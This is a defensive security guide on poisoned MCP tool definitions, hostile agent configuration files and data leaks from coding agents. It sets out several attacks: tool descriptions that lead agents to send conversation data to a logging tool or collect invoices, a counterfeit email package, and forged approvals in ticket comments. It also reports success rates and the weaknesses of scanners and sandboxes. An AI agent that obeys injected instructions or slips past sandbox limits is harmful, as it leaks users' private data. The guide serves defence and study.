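An attack requires a hosting service that allows branch names in the form of a hash. GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them. GitHub cited this restriction in its response about Copilot, and the researchers replied that Copilot can also install plugins from other hosts. A Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub is therefore much less exposed than "unpatched" implies.

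The attacker must also control the plugin's repository. AIR considers this realistic because its own test plugin reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed, and because it counted 925 skills that had been taken from their original maintainers. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it describes as unaffected, so it stands to benefit from alarm about the problem. Its figures concern control of plugins and skills and are not evidence that anyone has used Plugin4Shell in a real attack.

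### An approval procedure

The steps below apply to a new project and to a pull request from someone outside the team. Clients differ in how much of this work they do, and the steps describe their documented or tested behaviour in 2026 unless another date is given.

**1. Inspecting the files before opening the project.** Developers can read the files on the hosting service's website or with `git show`, which prints a file from another branch without switching to it. The main ones to check are `.mcp.json`, everything in the `.claude` and `.cursor` folders, and any hooks or editor settings. The Claude Code settings to search for are `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, `enabledMcpjsonServers` and `permissions.allow`, which Adversa AI singles out because it sees no legitimate reason to commit any of them to a repository. `.claude/settings.local.json` is meant for one developer's own preferences, but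 an attacker can commit it, and it overrides the project's shared settings.

A fresh clone is safer than a project folder sent as an archive, because the archive may include the sender's Git settings. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let such settings run commands in seven coding agents. Four had no fix at publication in September.

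**2. Read the full command in the file**, because a prompt may cut it off. In another Adversa AI finding, DeepJack, a link opened Cursor's installation dialog with a command so long that part of it scrolled out of view. Reject an entry if its arguments contain program code, a long encoded string or a download that goes straight to a shell, because an ordinary server rarely needs any of these.

An `npx` or `docker` command can look normal even if the software it fetches is hostile, so the developer has to check who publishes the package, where its source code is, and whether the entry specifies a version. For a container, the command also shows which of the developer's folders the server can open.

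**3. Starting without project servers.** Claude Code's trust prompt no longer offers the option to start without project servers, but managed settings, which override all others, can enforce it. A developer can install them on a single machine. Adversa AI recommends setting `enableAllProjectMcpServers` to false and `enabledMcpjsonServers` to an empty list, which prevents any file in a repository from approving a server. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that the company had seldom seen a secure managed configuration in use. A developer who can't change these settings can make a throwaway copy of the project and delete its agent configuration before opening the copy.

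It is worth testing the block with a harmless server, since clients report blocked servers very differently. Bughiu (2026), in *Fix*, compared them in August 2026:

| Client | What the user sees when policy blocks a server |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The server disappears from the list without a message |
| Copilot CLI | A notice at startup names the blocked servers |
| VS Code | The server stays in the list but is disabled |
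| Cursor | The server does not run, and the documentation describes no message |

In Claude Code, running `claude mcp add` for the same server does produce an explanation.

Approval should cover a server's exact content. An allowlist of names repeats the mistake behind MCPoison, because a hostile repository can use any name on the list. Claude Code's `enabledMcpjsonServers` is a list of names, but its `allowedMcpServers` policy can instead match a server's command or address. Bughiu warns administrators that a single command entry in that policy disables all the name entries for local servers. This tightens security, but servers that previously worked may disappear.

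After reading and accepting an entry, it is safest for developers to register the server themselves, outside the repository and with a fixed package version, so that later changes to the project's files can't alter the command. This doesn't control what the server returns once it is running, so the tool definitions need a separate check.

**5. Ask again after any change.** Cursor has done this for server entries since version 1.3. Claude Code did not do it for folders the developer had already trusted when Anthropic answered Breen, so the developer has to compare the files before switching branches:

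```
git diff main other-branch -- .mcp.json .claude .cursor
```

If the command prints anything, the approval process starts again at step 1. A team can automate part of this with a check that blocks pull requests changing these files until a person reviews them. Outsiders' branches belong in a separate copy of the project, outside any folder the developer has trusted and preferably in a container. The comparison has limits, because an agent can be tricked into changing its own settings after the developer approves them.

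For plugins, the developer can run a client version that verifies pinned commits. If no such version exists, the developer can turn off automatic updates and install only from hosts that reject branch names that look like commit hashes.

**6. Jobs that run outsiders' code should not have access to secrets.** Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code unattended on unreviewed pull requests, and suggests running it after the change is reviewed and merged into the main branch. If a team needs automatic reviews of outsiders' pull requests, the review job should have no deployment keys, signing certificates or production credentials. A check for changes to `.mcp.json` has to finish before the agent starts, because a hostile server can copy the job's environment variables within seconds.

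## Checking tool definitions before and after approval

Approving a launch configuration leaves the tool definitions unread, so they need their own review, preferably before an agent with credentials reads them. The checks go in this order:

1. Establish who publishes the server.
2. Read the complete metadata of every tool.
3. Scan the text for signs of injected instructions.
4. Compare the description with what the code does.
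5. Record the approved definitions.
6. Compare the record with what the server sends at each load.

A server that fails an early check needs no further work. There is no point in scanning an impostor's package.

### Who publishes the server

In September 2025, the security company Koi exposed an npm package named `postmark-mcp` that was stealing its users' email. The package offered tools for sending messages through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark publishes its own MCP server under the same name on GitHub, but had never published it on npm. According to Koi, an outsider copied that code and uploaded it to npm.

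A good reputation is no evidence that an uploader works for the company named on the package. Koi describes this uploader as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub account full of legitimate projects, a profile that would have reassured most reviewers. It is safer to start from the company's own documentation and follow its link to the server. Postmark likewise advises against using any package that claims to come from Postmark but isn't listed in its official documentation.

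A listing in a package registry is weaker evidence. The npm listing showed that some account had uploaded a package under that name, not that the account belonged to Postmark. A registry can verify who published an entry by making publishers prove that they control an account or web domain, but this check doesn't show that anybody has read the tool descriptions or that a remote server will send the same ones tomorrow.

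Some organisations keep their own list of acceptable publishers. Microsoft (2026) recommends keeping such an allowlist and documenting an owner for every third-party server before it goes into production. Microsoft also maintains a catalogue of its own servers, which identifies Microsoft as their publisher.

### Reading what the model will read

A reviewer can collect the definitions without exposing an agent to them. A short script built with an MCP SDK can start the server in a container without credentials, send `tools/list` and save the reply to a file. No model reads the text during this step, so instructions in it can't influence one. The reviewer then reads the whole file, including the parameter descriptions and annotations.

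The approval screen in a client is a poor substitute for the file, because it may not show all the text that the model receives. A client should show that text in full, character for character, before it asks for approval. It can also show a short summary, but the summary alone is not enough for a developer to approve, because it is not the text the model receives.

A dishonest server could also send the script one definition and the agent another. The review therefore needs to include a later comparison of the script's copy with the definition the client receives.

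### Annotations are the server's own claims

Most metadata influences only the model, but some clients also act on a tool's annotations. Since March 2025 the specification has defined four true-or-false hints about a tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | What the server claims if it is true | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something | True |
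| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

The default values are cautious, so a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. But a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, as the maintainers acknowledge in a Model Context Protocol blog post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered when reviewing the original proposal how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The final specification calls all annotations hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

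The maintainers think annotations are useful when the client already has a reason to trust the server. A company that runs its own servers can let read-only tools run without a prompt and require confirmation for destructive ones. A policy engine can combine annotations with other signals, for example to block open-world tools once a session has read private data. At the time of the post, no client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest example was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

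Annotations don't enforce anything or help a model resist prompt injection. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for developers who need a guarantee that a tool can't send data out. They add that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session, which no annotation on a single tool can capture.

A client can still use an untrusted server's annotations if it lets them add safeguards, such as confirmation prompts, but not remove them. If a tool is falsely marked as destructive, the developer spends a few seconds on an unnecessary prompt, whereas skipping a prompt because of a false read-only mark may result in lost files.

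### What a scanner catches

Reading every definition is practical for a developer with three servers, but a company with hundreds may want a program to pick out the suspicious ones. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner alongside their study of models and frameworks. It looks for encoded content, descriptions of more than 500 characters, and imperative verbs followed by a tool's name or a web address. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, including GitHub's.

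| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded content | 0 of 45 (0.0%) | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| Length | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The instruction check found every scenario that the scanner rejected. On this evidence, dropping the other two checks would have lost no detections and removed a third of the false alarms. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately named another tool on the same server.

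The scanner missed 25 scenarios. In some, the hostile text wasn't in a description, and in the rest, the wording didn't match the scanner's patterns. Attackers can also tune a description until it passes a filter.

How useful the alarms are depends on how rare malicious tools are. Suppose a company scans 1,000 definitions, of which 10 are malicious, and the scanner performs as it did in the test. On average the result would be:

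| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4.4 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Harmless | 71.3 | 918.7 | 990 |
| Total | 75.7 | 924.3 | 1,000 |

Only about 6% of the alarms would be real (4.4 of 75.7), so a reviewer would read about 17 flagged descriptions to find each malicious one. A clean result would lower the chance that a definition is malicious only from 1% to 0.6%. If 100 of the 1,000 were malicious, about 41% of the alarms would be real.

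The test rates apply only roughly to single descriptions. The scanner rejected a scenario if it flagged any description in it, and scenarios contained about two descriptions on average. Because this gave the scanner extra chances, its detection rate for one malicious description may be lower than 44.4%. But some scenarios had no hostile text in any description, which lowered the measured rate. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With a sample of 125, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 13%, or about 40 to 130 false alarms in the illustration.

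A scanner like this is useful for deciding which tool definitions to read first. If it blocked tools automatically, it would stop four malicious tools, miss six others, and disable about 71 benign ones.

### Adding a second model and runtime rules

A language model can judge wording that fixed patterns miss. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of check with two other defences. First, the client checks a cryptographic signature on each definition to detect changes after registration. A second model then reads the user's request, the chosen tool and its description, and decides whether the call is safe. Finally, fixed rules block risky patterns while the agent is running.

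The researchers tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 in a simulated office assistant with six tools, such as email and document search. Their hostile descriptions were subtle. One stated that the email tool automatically includes relevant information about the user and the organisation, for verification. Adding the defences separately and together gave these results:

| Defence | Unsafe tool calls | Attacks blocked | False positives | Average time |
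|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 41% | 7% | 4.8 s |
| Signatures | 29% | 49% | 9% | 5.1 s |
| Runtime rules | 27% | 53% | 14% | 5.5 s |
| Second model | 22% | 64% | 19% | 5.9 s |
| Full set | 15% | 74% | 22% | 6.5 s |

The full set cut unsafe calls by more than half, and the second model contributed most. But it also blocked about one legitimate call in five, which would make a coding agent tiresome to use. In a related comparison limited to tool poisoning, task success fell from 93.5% to 78.4%. Task success and false positives add up to 100% in every row of that comparison, so the drop appears to reflect the same failures as the false positives rather than additional ones.

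Signatures alone raised the share of blocked tool poisoning attacks only from 41.2% to 47.0%, because a signature can't show that the signed text is truthful.

Jamshidi and colleagues also searched for user prompts that made the attacks harder to block. The share of poisoning attacks blocked fell from 60% to 45% for GPT-5.3, from 49% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 42% to 30% for LLaMA-3.5. Someone who writes only a tool description can't choose the user's prompt, so this test gives the attacker more power than usual. But it shows that the defence depends on the user's prompt as well as the tool description.

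There are other reasons for caution. The researchers wrote both the hostile descriptions and the tools, and each test covered a single choice of tool. The second model is of the same general kind as the one it protects, and it reads the same hostile text. The reported false-positive rate for the second model alone is also inconsistent, at 18.8% in one table and 28.2% in another.

The false positives may be hard to remove. Jamshidi and colleagues collected 420 public tool descriptions and found that 24.5% contained risky cues like those in their attacks, such as references to user context or promises of automatic action. A filter that blocked every such phrase would reject about a quarter of ordinary tools.

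### Comparing the description with the code

A description can also be false without using urgent language or giving commands. If the source code is available, a reviewer can check whether the tool works as described and whether it needs everything it requests. Invariant Labs' calculator would fail the second check because its code doesn't use the free-text parameter.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, go further and discard the provider's description. Their system writes a new one from the code in three stages:

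1. It finds the function that runs when the model calls the tool, follows the calls from there, and cuts away code that the tool can never reach.
2. A language model summarises what remains and writes the input schema. Because an author could plant misleading text in the code, the system first deletes comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words.
3. The system turns the summary's claims into tasks, runs them with the real tool, and removes claims that turn out to be false.

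The last stage caught a plausible mistake in a spreadsheet tool's description. The model had written that the tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. When the system tried a formula without the sign, the tool returned an error, and the system corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with those generated by four different models. The improvement is small, but replacing the provider's text didn't make the tools harder to use. Many of the originals were poor. Seven of the 52 tools had no explanations of their arguments, and another 19 had only minimal descriptions. Generating a new description with the cheapest commercial model took 25.7 seconds and cost 1.3 cents.

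The security results are encouraging but limited. The researchers applied the system to seven published attacks, read the new descriptions, and found none of the hostile instructions or misleading claims in them. They did not run an agent on the descriptions.

Ye and colleagues also tested an attacker trying to influence the new description through names in the code. The agent chose between an original tool and a copy with flattering names, so a copy with no advantage would be chosen about half the time. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the copy between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience, but an attacker could publish the version from the best round. Some of that round's lead may be luck. The test also didn't measure whether a hostile instruction could survive in the new description.

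The system's main limits come from its design. It needs source code, currently in Python or TypeScript, and excludes remote servers. It also assumes that the code itself isn't malicious and leaves that check to malware scanners, so it doesn't protect users from a program that steals keys and is described accurately. The last stage runs the tool, so reviewers should use the system only in a sandbox. They also have to repeat the process whenever the code changes.

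### When the description changes after approval

All these checks apply to one version of the text, which isn't enough because the text can change later. Microsoft's warning about changed descriptions first appeared in a post by its incident response team on 30 June 2026. In the post's example, a finance team builds an agent to help with supplier invoices and connects it to a third-party server that validates bank details. The service owner approves the server without a separate security review.

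Later, a developer updates the server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now includes an instruction for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next call, supposedly for fraud detection. If the organisation's configuration doesn't require a new approval, the changed text takes effect immediately. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the server's operator receives the invoice data.

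Microsoft's post works through a scenario rather than reporting a particular breach. Microsoft writes that such techniques appeared in attacks on enterprise agents in 2026, but it gives no count and names no victim. It also says the scenario doesn't exploit a flaw in Copilot. The post is good evidence that some configurations accept a changed description without asking the user, but it doesn't show how often attackers take advantage of this. Microsoft recommends reviewing a change to a tool's description as strictly as a change to the agent's standing instructions. That recommendation applies to any client, although much of the post's advice involves Microsoft's own products.

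### Storing and comparing a hash

To detect such a change, a client can compute a cryptographic hash of the full definition at approval and store it. With the common hash function SHA-256, changing one character of the text produces a completely different value. In Python, computing the hash takes a few lines:

```python
import hashlib
import json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
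    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

Here `tool` is one complete entry from the server's list, with its name, description, input schema, annotations and anything else the server sent. Sorting the keys prevents a false alarm when the server sends the same fields in a different order.

Suppose a developer approves the issue tracker's `get_issue` tool on Monday. The hash values below are invented and shortened:

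| Day | What the server sends | Stored hash | New hash | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The original definition | None | `7c1e…` | Stores the hash and the text after approval |
| Tuesday | The same fields in a different order | `7c1e…` | `7c1e…` | Loads the tool |
| Wednesday | A new sentence in the explanation of `issue_id` | `7c1e…` | `b40d…` | Holds the tool back and shows the difference |
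| Thursday | The original definition and a new tool, `export_issues` | `7c1e…` for `get_issue` only | `7c1e…` and `e952…` | Loads `get_issue` and asks about the new tool |

On Wednesday, the main description is unchanged. A client that hashed only that field would have missed the new sentence.

The client should store the approved text as well as its hash, because a hash can show that something changed but not what. The record should also identify the server, so that another server can't inherit the approval by using the same tool name. It is useful to include the server's address or package version, the approval date and the approver's name. The agent should not be able to write to this record, because a hijacked agent could then approve a change itself.

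The comparison has to happen before the new text enters the model's context, every time the client receives a tool list. That includes the first load of a session, a reconnection and any refresh after a change notice. A weekly check from a central machine would miss a definition that is poisoned only briefly or for one developer.

None of the 12 set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares tool definitions between loads. All of them request the list of tools at most once per session, so detecting a change requires keeping a record of the definitions from one session to the next. The researchers expect the extra computation to be negligible. The developer has to review every change, even a corrected typo, but this usually takes seconds with the old and new text side by side.

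### What a matching hash misses

A matching hash shows that a tool definition is the one the developer approved. A definition that was malicious when approved will still match, so storing a hash does not replace the checks made before approval. If a client silently accepts the first definition it receives and that definition contains a poisoned description, later hash checks will keep passing it.

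The hash also covers only the definition's text, and the code behind it can change separately. The package impersonating Postmark became harmful this way. According to Koi, 15 versions of the package worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 only added one line of code, which put the uploader's address in the blind-copy field of every outgoing email. The tool definitions would have had the same hashes before and after the change.

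The model called the email tool with the right recipient and text, and the server then added the extra address. The attack didn't require the model to follow a malicious instruction, and the model had no way to notice the theft. An approval prompt that showed every argument in full would also have looked correct.

Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists version 1.0.16 and all later versions as malicious. The number of victims is unclear. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, little more than one week's worth at Koi's rate. Download counts also don't reliably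 show how many organisations use a package, so 300 may be far too high.

The uploader deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this didn't protect people who had already installed it. They had to remove it themselves and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

For a local server, the remedy is to record the code along with the text. A developer who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept running code without the extra line. Before upgrading to 1.0.16, they could have compared the two packages' files and found a single added line containing an unfamiliar email address. Most updates are longer, so a reviewer can start with the files that send data or run commands.

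### Signed definitions

A digital signature can show who wrote a tool definition, which a stored hash of the first copy the client receives can't. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP in which the provider signs each definition with a private key and the client verifies it with the matching public key. Standard MCP definitions had no such proof of origin at the time, and in November 2026 Shaikh and Montaruli still list signing among their recommended improvements.

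In the proposed extension, a client does the following when it receives a definition:

1. It verifies the signature and rejects the tool if verification fails.
2. It looks up the version the user approved. For a new tool or a newer version, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it reports possible tampering and asks again.
4. If the version is older than the approved one, it follows a policy set in advance, such as a warning or a block.
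5. After approval, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions that the tool requested.

The version check gives the user more context than a hash alone. A new version number with a valid signature suggests an ordinary update, while changed text under an old number is suspicious. Signatures would also have made the Postmark impersonation harder. The uploader could copy Postmark's code but not its private key, so a client that knew Postmark's public key and refused unsigned tools would have rejected the package.

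That condition is hard to meet because somebody has to distribute the public keys. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping them with the client, keeping them in a trusted registry or using a certificate system like the one for websites. The protection then depends on each provider keeping its private key secret, since anyone who steals the key can sign any tool definition. A dishonest provider can also sign malicious definitions with its own key.

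The proposal also tries to cover changes to a tool that leave its description the same. A definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests the underlying service accepts and the replies it gives. If the provider changes the contract, the hash changes and the user has to approve a new version. This would catch a service that starts to require more data. It would probably not have caught the line in `postmark-mcp`, since a program can copy its input to another address without changing the form of its requests or replies.

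### Local and remote servers

How much a reviewer can verify depends on where the server runs:

| Check | Local server with a fixed package version | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Follow the company's documentation to the package | Follow the company's documentation to the address |
| Metadata | Read and scan the full reply | Read and scan the full reply |
| Match with the code | Possible if the source is available and matches the package | The reviewer can't see which code is running |
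| Record | Definition hashes, version number and hashes of the package files | Definition hashes only |
| Later changes | Visible in both text and code | Visible in the text only |

The column for local servers applies only if the program doesn't download more code when it starts. For a remote server, published source code can help show what a tool should do, but it doesn't prove that the operator runs that code.

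Comparing tool definitions is still worthwhile for remote servers, where it is the only check on later changes. But if the definitions stay the same, the developer has no technical means of detecting whether the operator has started to keep or forward what the agent sends. Approving a remote server therefore means trusting its operator with every argument of every call.

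## Preventing data leaks while the agent works

Some hostile text will get past every review and reach the model. The safest approach is to assume this has already happened and work out what the agent could leak and by what route.

### Why nobody can rule out injection

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that a fully autonomous agent can't block every attack without also refusing some legitimate requests. Most defences look for instructions hidden in data, but an attacker can sometimes use a false statement instead. Suppose someone comments on ticket ENG-4521 that the team lead has approved sending the crash logs to an outside contractor. The agent should send the logs if this is true and refuse if a stranger made it up, but the comment's wording is the same in both cases.

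Their proof is short. Let p be the probability that the agent acts after reading the comment. The agent has the same information in both cases, so p is also the same:

chance of acting on the false approval + chance of refusing the true one = p + (1 − p) = 1

If an agent accepts every approval with the same probability p, whether the approval is true or false, no value of p will make it both rarely accept false approvals and rarely refuse true ones. At p = 0.1, for example, it accepts 10% of false approvals and refuses 90% of true ones.

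The proof assumes that the agent can't tell the two situations apart, that an attacker can produce the false one, and that the action is right in one and wrong in the other. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that every deployment contains such a pair, but they expect pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision. If the agent can ask the user, or check the approval against a record the attacker can't change, it can tell the situations apart and the theorem doesn't apply.

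They also attacked an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second model, which knew the assistant's standing instructions, rewrote each hostile email after every failure, with three parallel attempts of up to 15 rounds. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that had not been rewritten. Its instructions told it to send emails without asking the user, so the result shows a risk in agents that never ask for approval. The test used hostile emails rather than tool descriptions.

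The argument implies that a better filter won't be enough, because a filter can only examine the text. Other defences can still help. A fixed ban sets p to zero, but it also blocks any legitimate use of the banned action. A coding agent almost never has a good reason to send a private key to a third party, so banning that blocks almost no legitimate work. Posting a comment on a ticket is often exactly what the task requires, so banning comments would prevent leaks through them but also stop the agent from completing those tasks.

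Stating limits explicitly also helps. In another of their tests, a colleague's email combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one to message an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said in one sentence that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. However, nothing enforces that instruction if the model disregards it.

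### A logging tool that receives the conversation

An agent may leak data after it has completed its task correctly. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a hostile server that offers a tool for saving logs. A description on the hostile server leads the agent to call this tool once it has finished the real task. The call sends the attacker the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's reply and the agent's answer. The user still gets the correct answer.

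The researchers ran 555 tasks on five legitimate servers: 160 each for GitHub, Mapbox and PayPal, 40 for YFinance (market data) and 35 for Playwright (browser automation). An attack counted as successful if the logging call came after the last legitimate call and immediately before the answer. The attack success rates were:

| Model | GitHub | Mapbox | PayPal | YFinance | Playwright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
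| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 77.1% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | No valid calls | No valid calls |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 86.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% | 93.5% |

GPT-5 wrote its tool calls in an invalid format on two servers, so those results are not evidence that it resisted the attack. In the other 18 combinations of model and server, between 77% and 96% of the four fields in a successful leak were accurate. The share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18. In the other two, GPT-5's completion rate fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 on Mapbox. A developer who judges an agent by whether it completes its tasks would usually have missed the leak.

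All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the study doesn't include the newer Anthropic models that resisted nearly all of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks. Outside the test software, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also both made the extra call after a GitHub task. Hu and colleagues tried only one configuration of each, so their test shows that the leak can happen in these applications but not how often.

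They then tested defences with GPT-4o on the GitHub tasks:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | None |
| Repeating the user's request to the model | 59.6% | −4.3 points |
| GPT-4o reviews the descriptions first | 55.4% | −5.6 points |
| IPIGuard, which plans calls as a graph of dependencies | 60.5% | −2.3 points |

Two detectors also performed poorly. DataSentinel classified all 100 malicious tool descriptions as safe. An instruction detector caught 91 of them but also flagged 136 of 159 benign descriptions.

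Hu and colleagues propose that the client should separately authorise any call that carries one server's data to another or isn't needed for the answer. They didn't test this, but it targets the right step, because the attack works only if the client lets the agent call the logging tool without separate authorisation, and the data being sent is visible in that call.

### Keeping secrets out of reach

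An agent can't leak a key that it can't read, whichever model it uses and however clever the hostile text. This control needs care because different parts of an agent obey different rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic explains, a sandbox rule against reading a folder doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. Permission rules govern that tool, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. A developer who wants to protect SSH keys can set both in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

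```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.ssh"]
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code can remove chosen environment variables before it runs each sandboxed command. A Codex permission profile can make particular files unreadable while still letting the agent edit the project.

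These settings also block some legitimate work. For example, a sandboxed Git command can't read the key, so the developer may have to push the code personally. The settings don't apply to a local MCP server, which runs with the developer's full access. They also don't protect a password that the developer has pasted into the conversation, or data the agent needs for its task, which is what Log-To-Leak steals.

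### Short-lived, narrow credentials

When the agent needs a credential, the developer can limit what a thief could do with it by restricting its scope and lifetime. For example, a token might allow only reading one repository and expire after an hour. The narrow scope protects more against data theft, because a script can copy a repository in seconds. The short lifetime helps mainly when someone later finds the token in a log or a stolen file.

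MCP doesn't guarantee that access tokens are short-lived or have narrow permissions. The NSA points out that servers rely on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and that the core specification doesn't require tokens to expire or rotate. The developer has to get these limits from the service that issues the token, and some services offer only tokens with broad permissions.

OpenAI designed the credentials for its hosted agents on the assumption that they could be stolen. It warns that code written by the agent can read the key in the agent's environment, so that key can only connect the environment to the service. The more powerful application key stays outside the environment. This adds a key to manage and replace. A hijacked agent can still misuse whatever access a well-designed credential allows.

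### Sandboxes and their exits

A sandbox limits the damage from commands nobody foresaw. It has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic notes that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Some tools don't work inside Claude Code's shell sandbox, so Claude Code lets the model retry failed commands outside it. In manual mode, the developer sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed" unless an existing permission rule already allows the command. For example, a developer who has allowed every `curl` command to avoid prompts about downloads has also allowed `curl` to run outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code quit if the sandbox can't start.

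Commands that a developer excludes from the sandbox run without its restrictions. Anthropic warns against excluding a tool that acts on files in the project, because the agent can edit those files and then have the tool run them with full access.

The shell sandbox doesn't contain MCP servers, so a developer who uses third-party servers needs a sandbox that covers them too. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists the options. Its sandbox runtime, a separate program still in beta, can enclose either the whole agent, including its servers and file tools, or a single MCP server. A container does the same but takes more setup, and a virtual machine gives the strongest isolation. Sandboxing each server separately takes longer, but then a log-search tool, for example, can't read what the Git tool needs.

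### Permitted destinations

A list of permitted network addresses stops the agent from sending a file to the attacker's own site, which is the simplest form of theft. The list needs some maintenance, because package installs and tests fail until someone adds the addresses they need.

Data can still leave through an allowed address. In the NSA's GitHub example, data leaks from a private repository to a public one. If the agent is allowed to contact `github.com` because the team keeps its code there, a network filter won't stop this leak even when it works as configured. A domain name doesn't indicate who will read the data, so data can leak through any allowed service where strangers can read or receive content.

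The NSA recommends a stricter filter, either an outgoing proxy that permits only specific URLs and access methods or a data loss prevention system. A proxy could allow downloads from the team's own repositories and refuse uploads to any others. The proxy takes more work than a list of domains because it must decrypt traffic to see the full URL. For GitHub, a token that can't write to public repositories may be easier.

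A filter also has to cover the route the data takes. Claude Code's list of allowed domains applies to sandboxed commands but not to its WebFetch tool. OpenAI's hosted agents connect to remote MCP servers from OpenAI's service, so a firewall around the developer's machines can't block that traffic. The Log-To-Leak attack would get past most lists of allowed domains, because a remote server has to be reachable for its tools to work.

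### Separate sessions for sensitive work

Log-To-Leak works only when the hostile server and the private data are in the same session. A developer can keep them apart by connecting only the necessary servers when working on private code, and trying out new servers in a separate session without credentials. Even a successful injection there can leak little of value.

The NSA similarly recommends that organisations group public tools around public data and provide separate, controlled access to tools that handle sensitive information. For private data, it prefers a local server, which avoids handing the data to a remote operator but gives the server's code more access to the machine.

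Using separate sessions for private data and outside services rules out tasks that need both, such as comparing private code with results from an outside search service. The separation also fails if the sessions share a folder, a login or the agent's long-term memory. For example, agents running in two windows on the same laptop aren't effectively separated if both can read the same home folder.

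### Confirmation, and why people stop reading

A confirmation prompt is the only control here that uses information the model doesn't have, namely the developer's knowledge of what they asked for. In Log-To-Leak, a prompt that displayed every argument would have shown GitHub data being sent to an unrelated logging tool. For this to work, the client has to show the full values, the server that will receive them and, ideally, where each value came from.

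Each approval prompt takes some attention, and almost all of them concern harmless actions. A developer who sees 50 prompts a day answers 1,000 in a month of 20 working days. If one of them concerns a hostile action, approving without reading gives the right result the other 999 times, so the developer gets into the habit of not reading the prompts.

The evidence that this happens with coding agents is indirect. Inventive HQ, an IT guidance site, cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Most of the original prompts therefore concerned actions that a sandbox could contain without anyone's approval. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, though fewer prompts are easier to read. It makes sense to let the sandbox handle routine commands and keep prompts for calls that send data to another server, publish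 something or leave the sandbox.

Some clients can let software, rather than the user, decide whether to approve an agent's actions. OpenAI lets Codex users choose an automatic reviewer, and Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier. This avoids lapses caused by boredom, but a reviewer that has only the agent's information faces the same problem as the agent in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof.

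### Isolated planning

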